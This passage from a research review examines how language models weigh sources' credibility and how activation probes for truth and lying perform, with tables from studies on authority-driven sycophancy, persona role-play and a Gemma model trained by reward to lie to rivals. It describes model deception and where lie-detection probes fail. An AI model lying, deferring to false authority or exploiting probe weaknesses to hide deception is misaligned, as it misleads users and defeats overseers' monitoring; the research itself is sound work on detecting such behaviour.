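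These agents had to infer the adviser's motives from the advice. Models may do better when a text states a speaker's incentives. Robinson and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wu and others in which models responded well to speakers' incentives in controlled settings, but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

### A good record on another subject

Fricker argued that a listener needs a separate estimate of a speaker's reliability for each subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far models carry a record from one subject to another. In an invented village, two people forecast each week whether the river will be high or low. One is right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorses an explanation of some local event. A recurring summer fever, for example, comes either from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground.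 The models rated each explanation from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it:

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
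| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If high and low water are equally likely, the better forecaster's forecast should be rated about 90 and the other's about 50, a difference of 40. Qwen and Claude Sonnet come close to that difference. All six models clearly use the record on the subject it covers, unlike the models that ignored the observers' records in the work by Zhang and colleagues. The numerical scale may help, since it can show a small effect that a forced choice would hide.

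Five models also applied the source's record to claims about natural causes. Guan treats this as the expected result and Llama as the exception. But someone who predicts river levels well may not know what causes fevers, so Llama's narrower use of the record is arguably closer to Fricker's advice.

A forecaster's record hardly affected the models' ratings of claims about spiritual causes. The models may have treated the record as irrelevant to those claims, or their initial ratings may have been too low for any endorsement to raise. Haiku rated the claims at 3.7 without an endorsement. The better forecaster's record of 18 right and 2 wrong might suggest multiplying the odds by 9, which would raise that rating to about 26, so an endorsement could have had a visible effect. Qwen's initial rating was 0, which no multiplication of the odds can raise.

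A second version of the test asked the models to answer as a lifelong villager in a world where spirits exist. Initial ratings of spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. The better record now added 18.4 points to Qwen's ratings of spiritual claims and 14.8 to its ratings of natural ones, so Qwen's earlier result was probably due to its low initial ratings. The better record added only 6.3 points to Sonnet's ratings of spiritual claims and 26.9 to its ratings of natural ones, although the initial ratings were similar. Haiku and GPT-5 showed the same pattern as Sonnet, which suggests that these three models treated the record as irrelevant to spirits.

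How the forecasters explained their success also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, that forecaster's advantage on natural causes in the original version fell in every model, from 22.9 to 7.9 points in Sonnet. In the village where spirits exist, the same explanation raised the advantage on spiritual causes in Sonnet from 3.0 to 14.4 points. The forecasting record was identical in both cases, so Sonnet's response depended on what the record seemed to be evidence of, not only on the success rate in the prompt. Because Sonnet was playing a villager, though, it is hard to tell whether it was reasoning about spirits or acting like someone who believes in them.

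### How firmly a model holds what a source has told it

All these experiments measure how far a claim moves a model's answer. A source's reliability should also affect how easily later evidence moves the answer back. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content (the answer) from its weight (the amount of evidence it is worth).

If a coin's chance of heads is unknown and every value is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 in 40 both give 0.5, so the two beliefs have the same content. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, the first belief rises to 12/14, or 0.86, and the second only to 31/52, or 0.60.

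The researchers measured weight by giving a model some initial evidence, then m new tosses, and fitting

answer = c + a × (share of heads in the old evidence) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

weight = m × a/S

Here a measures how much the old evidence still counts, S measures how much the new tosses count, and c is a constant. For an ideal reasoner, the ratio of a to S is n to m, so the weight is n. A record of 64 tosses, or a sentence that summarises it, should therefore have a weight of 64.

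In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the text listed them and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The weight also changed with the wording of the question, even when the correct answer was the same.

In another condition, the text said that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95 or 55 per cent of the time, then gave the source's estimate of the coin's chance of heads. A listener should rely less on the source with the poorer record from the start, and should abandon either source's estimate if enough tosses contradict it. Of the six models that Li and colleagues studied in most detail, only Qwen3 32B did both. When asked to predict the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the source's figure even after sixteen new tosses. The other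 five models revised the figure, but gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. When asked instead for the chance of heads on the next toss, Llama also revised the figure, and the weights the other models gave it fell by factors of 3 to 29.

A model can therefore give a sensible answer just after hearing from a source but later revise it far too little or too much. Learn2Discern and the experiments with hints can't detect this because they stop after one update.

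The weights became nearly correct when models reasoned in writing. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. This gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Li and colleagues conclude that models reread the text to recover the amount of evidence whenever a question requires it, rather than storing that amount along with an answer. They also tried to increase the weight of an 8-toss record in Llama 3.1 8B by adding the average difference between the model's activations on 64-toss and 8-toss records. The weight stayed between 3 and 5, while a real 64-toss record had a weight of 17.

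The same account would explain why restating the observers' records helped the larger Qwen models use them, but nobody has tested the account on a source's reliability. If the account is right, a probe at the word "nine" in Dana's claim might not detect her credibility, even if the model later weighs her claim correctly.

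## What credibility looks like inside the model

Several teams have looked for credibility in models' activations. Most varied how trustworthy a source looked by changing its job title, writing style or use of statistics, but gave no record of how often it had been right. The signals they found may therefore not represent how reliable a speaker is.

### An analyst with impossible figures

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a work chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party each estimate the same number. The number was the share of customers a start-up keeps, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. Each model then had to give a single estimate of its own.

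In one chat about the start-up, the other sources favour a figure of about 82 per cent and the analyst says 49, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03. With 2,400 customers, the interval should extend about two points either side, since 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) is 0.02. In other versions the analyst describes the same method with valid statistics or none, gives only the figure, or uses jargon that doesn't suit the task. The researchers measured the analyst's pull as

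influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

An estimate of 62 would give (62 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.61. The table shows the analyst's influence when nobody else agreed, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a checklist of statistical errors for the model to look for.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
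|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. Yet when the models reviewed the start-up claim on its own, all six identified the specific flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. (They also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only correct diagnoses.)

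The three scenarios differ more than these averages suggest. The flaw in the advertising claim is a p-value too small for the design of the experiment. No model identified it in more than 23 per cent of reviews, so the claim's influence in the group is unsurprising. In the start-up scenario, some models did discount the impossible interval. Sonnet gave the analyst 66 per cent of the four sources' combined influence when the statistics were valid, and 44 per cent when they were impossible or absent. It treated impossible statistics as no better than none, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader would.

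The evidence is strongest in the disease scenario, where the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97, which is impossibly high given the measurement error. Opus identified this flaw in 96 per cent of reviews, but in the group it gave the analyst 84 per cent of the influence, compared with 75 per cent when the analyst reported a plausible 0.71. Opus questioned the statistic in its written reasoning in under 2 per cent of cases, and even then it usually endorsed the analyst.

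With the checklist, the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that the checklist produced only blanket scepticism, but the wider gap shows that models can apply at least part of what they know in a group discussion if someone tells them what to check.

### What the probes and the tracing found

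To see what the models represent during this task, Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, at the last token of the prompt in layer 8. One probe separated suitable methods from unsuitable jargon, and another separated valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another:

| Probe | Setting | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable method | Group chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
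| Valid statistics | Group chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid statistics | Claim on its own | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The first two rows are ordinary AUROCs. The third uses the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a perfectly inverted probe counts as perfect. Without this adjustment, its averages would be 0.40 and 0.46. The validity probe trained on the disease claims had an AUROC of 0 on the other two scenarios, meaning it ranked every impossible statistic above every valid one. The impossible figure is unusually small in two scenarios (a narrow interval or a tiny p-value) and unusually large in the third, so these probes may be detecting the size of a number. Even for a claim on its own, the models show no common signal that its statistics are impossible.

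In the group chat, the validity probes stopped transferring in either direction. But a probe trained and tested within the start-up scenario still reached 0.995 in OLMo, so the activations there still distinguished the impossible interval from the valid one.

The signal for a suitable method is more robust. Removing the direction associated with message length lowered OLMo's figure from 0.92 to 0.79, and removing the one for density of technical terms lowered it only to 0.89. But a suitable method is a property of the message rather than the speaker. Someone with a poor record can describe a good method, and we can't infer from Dana's record of 19 out of 20 how she checks opening hours.

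To test whether the analyst's description affects the answer, the researchers used causal tracing. They added random noise to the model's initial representation of the description, which disrupted its estimate, then restored the original activations at selected tokens, one layer at a time. They measured

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

where each term is the first digit the model would give on average. If that digit is 5.5 normally, 7.5 with noise and 6.0 after the restoration, recovery is 0.75.

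In Qwen, restoring the description's tokens helped most in the lower layers, and restoring the last token helped more from around layer 50 of 64. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical. The description had a large effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the others agreed.

This is evidence that the description influences the estimate and that the model processes both kinds of statistics in much the same way. It isn't evidence that the probe's direction carries the influence, because the restoration brings back everything at those tokens, including intervals that repeat the analyst's figure. The dependence on agreement is also less telling than it looks, because a sensible reader would care less about the analyst's method too if other sources had already given a similar number.

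The chats also varied disclosures about the sources' interests, which raised the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for a sound method with valid statistics. These disclosures mixed motives with good and bad track records. In one, the analyst's model had predicted the spring surge before state surveillance caught it, while in another, the state's network had missed the first wave by two weeks. Such remarks should push trust in opposite directions, so the small average is weak evidence about how the models treat either motives or track records.

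### Writing style, job titles and readers' impressions

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) comes closer to studying sincerity. It used 1,400 accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for how trustworthy they seemed. Probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted whether the rating was high or low with at most 62 to 67 per cent accuracy. These figures are on the high side because they come from the best of roughly a thousand attention heads in each model. More complex probes did only slightly better. The ratings record readers' impressions, and a practised liar might be rated highly, so the probes don't measure whether the writers believed what they wrote.

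In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) wrote correct answers in the styles of a professor and a high-school pupil, without naming either speaker. The pupil's style describes gene editing as "kinda like" find-and-replace. They used the average difference in activations between the two styles as a direction for expert style. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to accept a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to a physician. Style and title therefore appear to share part of a representation, though the researchers compared the result with the unsteered model and not with the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same size.

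Job titles affect models' answers. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy on medical questions by 36 percentage points, and the same hint from a first-year student cut it by 2. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, looked for the cause in three other models. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations with no hint from its activations with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the model's ordinary activations reproduced 63 to 82 per cent of the switches to the wrong answer. Adding the average difference across questions instead reproduced at most 7 per cent.

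The researchers infer that the authority signal is specific to each question, but there is a simpler explanation. They took the activations from the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, so each difference probably includes the model's new answer. Because that answer is sometimes A and sometimes C, averaging the differences cancels it out.

Their claim that authority erases the correct answer has a similar problem. When a physician's hint changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, a probe for the correct letter fell to about 5 per cent accuracy, below the 25 per cent expected by chance. A probe can score that far below chance only by consistently picking another letter, so it was probably tracking the model's current answer, as Tran's truth probe did. In one example, Gemma still explained the physiology correctly, then chose an option that contradicted its explanation.

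Joswin and colleagues also found that their authority directions were nearly at right angles to a "knowledge" direction. But they built the knowledge direction from questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly, all without a hint, so it may represent how hard a question is.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion sways models regardless of how much expertise the user claims. Joswin and colleagues reply that those users asserted their own expertise and described their skill without naming a recognised profession. Both results can be right, since models may give little weight to a claim of expertise that anyone could make.

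### Rumours, verified sources and mastheads

The best evidence that models use such an internal signal comes from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026). Each prompt contains a false claim, stated either confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B accepted the confident version 90 per cent of the time and the rumour 14 per cent. The researchers found an authority direction by comparing confident and hesitant versions of true claims. For the false claims, they then swapped only the activations' positions along this direction between the confident and rumour versions, in eight layers.

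They report that the exchange closed 68 per cent of the gap in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 30 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. The measure adds two effects together:

gap closure = (rise for the rumour + fall for the confident claim) / original gap

A perfect exchange would move each version all the way to the other's rate and score 200 per cent, so the average exchange covered 34, 28 and 15 per cent of the gap. The effect is still real, since random directions did almost nothing.

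The direction was built from true claims but also worked on false ones, so it can't simply represent truth. It may represent how well supported a claim is rather than anything specific to speakers, because directions built from confident wording, credible sources, cited evidence and general agreement all worked on one another's prompts.

The signal also depends on the subject. On questions about materials, a direction learned from colours closed 9 per cent of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57 per cent. For facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject identified authority in the other almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but exchanging it hardly changed the answers. Each exchange was made at a single layer, so intervening on more layers at once might have worked.

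Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked whether models distinguish who is endorsing an answer. They attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. They found a direction for each kind of endorsement and removed it from the activations. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model accepted the wrong answer:

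| Model | Direction removed | Answer from source | Answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0 | −34 |

The separation is clear in the first two models but one-sided in OLMo, where removing the source direction weakened the user's influence at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that they share a large component for "someone endorses this answer" and differ in a small one for who endorses it. Pushing only along the difference changed acceptance as expected in all three models, which supports their suggestion. But all the endorsed answers in these tests were wrong, so it is unclear whether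 the models would still accept a source's correct answers after the removal.

A newspaper's name carries a real-world reputation. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models the same articles under different mastheads and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The log-odds of "yes" in Qwen2.5-VL 7B ranged from 6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the scores correlated with professional ratings at 0.88. The masthead mattered 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing. Liao and Cao describe this as the source overriding the evidence, but relying on the masthead seems reasonable because the question was about the source.

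Liao and Cao also conclude that masthead and content act through one mechanism, because copying activations in layers 19 to 21 transferred both effects equally well. If true, this would support the view that a model has a single credibility signal. But they copied all the last token's activations, and two separate signals stored there would also transfer equally well. When they asked the model whether the article cited specific sources, its answer depended on the content and not the masthead. Steering against credibility under trusted mastheads reduced the masthead's effect by 41 per cent but preserved 75 per cent of the model's sensitivity to content, so the two effects are at least partly separable.

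### The three tests applied

The table applies the earlier tests of separateness to each property.

| Work | What varied | Readability | Dissociation | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and Goley | Whether a method suits the task | Passes | From valid statistics | Not tested |
| Yeo and colleagues | Readers' impressions | Weak | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mammen and colleagues | Expert style | Not tested | From truth, by design | Fails between style and title |
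| Joswin and colleagues | Medical title | Titles differ | Unclear | Fails: the average has no effect |
| Shih and colleagues | Support for a claim | Passes | From truth | Partial, and weak across subjects |
| Kumar and Chopra | Source or user | Passes | From the answer endorsed | Partial |
| Liao and Cao | Outlet | Passes | From quality of sourcing | Partial |

The outlets' reputations come closest to a track record, but a model could learn them from what people say about newspapers, without any data on how often each one is right. None of these experiments varied what the speaker believed. Models have internal signals that affect how much they trust a claim, and at least one of these is distinct from truth, but nobody has shown that any of them represents a speaker's reliability.

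### Eight versions of Dana's claim

A better experiment would vary the truth, Dana's belief and her track record independently. Each text would give the opening time posted on the museum's door, then what Dana has been told, and then whether she is usually right or often misinformed. Every text would end with the same sentence, "Dana says the museum opens at nine."

| Case | Museum opens at | Dana thinks | Record | Single signal |
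|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | nine | nine | 19 of 20 | +3 |
| Honest mistake | ten | nine | 19 of 20 | +1 |
| Lie | ten | ten | 19 of 20 | −1 |
| Lie that happens to be true | nine | ten | 19 of 20 | +1 |
| Lucky guess | nine | nine | 4 of 20 | +1 |
| Typical mistake | ten | nine | 4 of 20 | −1 |
| Misinformed lie | ten | ten | 4 of 20 | −3 |
| Misinformed lie that happens to be true | nine | ten | 4 of 20 | −1 |

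The experimenter would train one probe for each property. Belief and record are balanced across the true and false claims, so they cancel out of the averages for the truth probe. The same holds for the other two probes.

High scores across all eight cases wouldn't show that the model represents the three properties separately, however. Suppose it stores only their sum, counting 1 for each favourable property and −1 for each unfavourable one, as in the last column. The true claims then score 3, 1, 1 and −1, and the false ones 1, −1, −1 and −3. A true claim scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairings and ties in four, so the truth probe's AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81, counting each tie as half. The belief and record probes would also reach 0.81 by reading the same number.

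The separate-variable and single-signal accounts differ most in cases where one property disagrees with the other two. Dana's honest mistake is one such case. A lie that happens to be true because the liar was misinformed has the opposite value on all three properties. If the model has separate variables, the truth probe should rank the lie above the honest mistake. If it has a single signal, the probe would rank the honest mistake higher every time, giving an AUROC of 0 on this pair.

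The experimenter would then swap the records of these two cases inside the model, without changing the text, and ask three questions. The third concerns a new claim from Dana about when the café opens.

| Case after the exchange | Question | Separate variables | Single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, now with a poor record | When does the museum open? | Ten | Ten |
| | When does Dana think it opens? | Nine | Moves towards ten |
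| | Is she right about the café? | Less likely | Less likely |
| Misinformed lie that happens to be true, now with a good record | When does the museum open? | Nine | Nine |
| | When does Dana think it opens? | Ten | Moves towards nine |
| | Is she right about the café? | More likely | More likely |

In this case, the question about Dana's belief distinguishes the accounts. The plain case would test the effect on truth. Giving Dana a poor record there should leave the answer about the museum's opening time at nine if the variables are separate, but move it towards ten if there is only one signal.

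The texts should express Dana's record in several ways, such as a list of past answers, because a probe might otherwise detect only the number 19. Liao and Cao found that a simple probe could separate trusted from distrusted outlets perfectly even in the first layer, where it can only have been recognising the outlets' names. The experimenter should read and change the activations at the later questions as well as at the claim, because the work on lookbacks showed that a model may not retrieve the information it needs until a question requires it.

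No published study seems to have varied all three properties independently. Shih and colleagues ran the closest intervention, but their prompts state how well supported a claim is without giving a speaker's belief or record. Guan's study of village forecasters comes closest on the speaker's record, but it measured only the models' ratings. The stories about Noor's milk separate truth from belief inside a model, but they don't cover how often Noor is right.

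## What this means for lie detection

A speaker can say something false without lying, so a lie detector has to identify what the speaker believes. Researchers commonly use a definition that goes back to the philosopher Don Fallis (2009). In the version that von Klinski and colleagues quote, an AI lies if it "states something it believes to be false". Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use much the same definition and note that in everyday usage, lying typically also requires an intention to deceive.

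Suppose a detector reads the facts perfectly and raises an alarm whenever Dana says something false:

| Dana says nine | True? | Does she believe it? | Alarm? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | yes | yes | no | no |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lie | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lie that happens to be true | yes | no | no | yes |

The detector wrongly flags honest mistakes and misses lies that happen to be true. Honest mistakes cause most of its errors, because they are usually more common than lies. Suppose Dana makes 1,000 yes-or-no claims, her beliefs are right 95 per cent of the time, and on 20 occasions she says the opposite of what she believes. The detector raises 68 alarms, of which 49 are honest mistakes and only 19 are lies.

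A truth direction may work better when the model is the speaker, provided that it tracks what the model treats as true rather than what is true. An out-of-date answer that the model treats as true is an error but not a lie, and a direction that tracked the facts would wrongly flag it. A good lie detector will therefore miss any factual error that the model treats as true.

### Whose belief counts when the model plays a part

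The designer of a lie detector has to choose whether to judge statements against the model's default beliefs or against the beliefs of the character it is playing, because the two standards can give opposite results. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the statement contradicts the model's default belief, but the character is sincere. If the same character says that the Earth is round to pass a geography exam, the statement agrees with the default belief, but the character is lying.

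Von Klinski's team judged lies against the model's default belief. They asked each question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong. A later statement in character counted as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's answer. The team chose this standard because a user who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot is exposed to the same false content whatever is going on inside the model.

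The opposing argument is that playing a role isn't lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's racing pulse and ramrod-straight posture, and assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this as dishonest. But when the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, and when told to stop role-playing, it nearly always returned to its ordinary identity. If the model takes the scene for fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

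Some prompts seem to go further and change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, so obedience to the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. By the default-belief standard, Gemini is lying when it calls itself Qwen, but on Smith and colleagues' reading it is only mistaken. Cooney and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the model know, in that context, that it is lying. This requirement is closer to the ordinary meaning of "lying" but much harder to check.

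The default belief is the better standard for protecting users, and an experimenter can establish it just by asking the assistant. But even a perfect detector of this kind would flag statements throughout a novel narrated by a flat-earther, so someone would still have to judge from the context whether a reader could be misled.

### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 "anti-factual" personas, including an astrologer, a Victorian who blames cholera on foul air and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The lead author checked the responses by hand. The models wrote these answers themselves, whereas Sturgeon's team had mostly applied their probe to prepared statements in a user's message.

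The team tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat. Most separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones quite well in Llama, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in this comparison every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a persona's, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting only which prompt was used.

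To remove that clue, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The conspiracy theorist now says either that the Moon landing was real or that the government filmed it in Hollywood. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually scored the false answer as more honest.

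In this control, the model would not normally have given the true answer, and unfamiliar text might disrupt a probe on its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unfamiliar one.

### Brackets, quizzes and Nora's arithmetic

To find out what the probes had picked up, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

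- Likelihood: in a quiz that awards points only for wrong answers, the model comes to expect another wrong answer.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round ones while the wrong answer follows the instruction.

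The table gives AUROCs for Llama. A value near 0 means that the probe follows the competing property and not the truth.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
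| Role-play with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The worst results are on compliance with instructions, where the earlier probes in the table mostly scored an incorrect answer in the required brackets as more honest than a correct answer in other brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat training links compliance and honesty, because it teaches models both to follow instructions and to be honest, and a dishonest answer breaks a rule.

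This only partly explains the failures under persona prompts. The two earlier probes that performed best under those prompts, scoring 0.901 and 0.885, did very badly on brackets. In Gemma 4, by contrast, the "did you lie" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The researchers take this to mean there are confounders they haven't found.

Nora's test is the most relevant to whether a truth signal follows the facts or the speaker, and its results vary between models. The probe trained on true and false statements in chat form scored 0.791 in Llama, 1.000 in Gemma 4 and 0.000 in Gemma 3, where it ranked every answer that agreed with Nora above every answer that didn't. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that detects truth in one model and a probe that tracks a character's opinion in another.

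The new probe is trained on the same true and false statements, plus questions with a hostile instruction. For example, the prompt orders the model always to say "No", then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest. The true answer is now neither the compliant one nor the likely one, so the probe can't use compliance or likelihood as a shortcut. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising because its training data targeted the same weaknesses. The persona results are better evidence because its training included no personas. Adding the hostile questions raised the AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to about 0.976 in Llama and from 0.215 to 0.988 in Gemma 4.

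The new probe did worst on fictional characters, falling to 0.693 for a British wizard in Gemma 3. In that model, an earlier probe scored higher on average (0.934 versus 0.900). The study covers only single exchanges, so it doesn't show what would happen in conversations like the one about chakras, which reversed the truth signal in the same Gemma model. The team also dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the assistant's default beliefs match the facts throughout the data, and the new probe may be detecting either the beliefs or the facts. Testing it on questions where the assistant is consistently mistaken would show which, and only a probe that detects the default beliefs would be a lie detector.

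When a short persona prompt has a model play a character, the activations at the end of the model's answer still show whether the answer is true, even when the character would say the opposite.

### Under orders to deceive

These failures suggest that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions may learn a property of the speaker rather than of the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

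The probe that fell from 0.862 to 0.438 comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Its training data contain each true scientific statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, with its last few words removed. Because the same words carry both labels and only the instruction differs, the easiest thing for the probe to learn is whether the speaker was told to deceive.

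A probe that had learned only this would separate answers that follow different prompts, but it would give the same score to answers that follow the same prompt. Since ties count as half, its AUROC on those answers would be 0.5. The real probe scored 0.438 in Llama, 0.613 in Gemma 3 and 0.607 in Gemma 4, all fairly close to 0.5.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, provides more direct support. Probes trained on such instructions read responses that gave no information on the matter in question, so there was nothing in them to lie about. The probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. Jayabahu also works out how often the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" when half of the examples have each instruction:

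agreement = ½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

If a model lies 2 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 90 per cent under the second, and each instruction is used equally often, the labels for instruction and lying agree in 94 per cent of cases. A probe that detects only the instruction could therefore score very well as a lie detector on such data.

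Other results don't fit the idea that the probes track only the speaker. If Goldowsky-Dill's probe did, it would score 0.5 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, but it scored 0.819. The wording alone may suggest a different speaker, since the conspiracy theorist's answer begins "It's obvious that the government faked the Moon landing", or the probe may also respond to whether an answer suits its prompt. A similar probe from Zou and colleagues scored 0.824, 0.201 and 0.547 in the three models under the shared persona prompt, and no single explanation accounts for all three scores.

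If the interpretation is even partly right, these probes detect something like sincerity, which is half of what makes a speaker credible, but only the model's own sincerity. That signal could help flag a whole conversation for checking, but it couldn't identify which statement was the lie. If Dana lies about the museum and tells the truth about the café, the signal would mark the speaker as insincere in both sentences.

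### Two labels that agree on every honest answer

Jayabahu's main result concerns probes trained only on honest behaviour. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials can't distinguish them, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe trained on well-informed, honest speakers has the same problem.

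With rivals the two labels are always opposite. Suppose the probe gives four rival trials these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

As a truth detector, the probe should score A and B above C and D. Of the four pairs, only B and C come out in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it should score C and D higher, and it does so in the other three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Every pair that counts against one label counts in favour of the other, so for any scores at all

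AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

The identity follows from the labels alone, so it isn't evidence about any particular model, but it changes how to interpret a very low score. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for truth at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. The same probe scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. A second probe, trained on allies and rivals together, recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

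The ambiguity doesn't determine which label a probe will track. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on allies in those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

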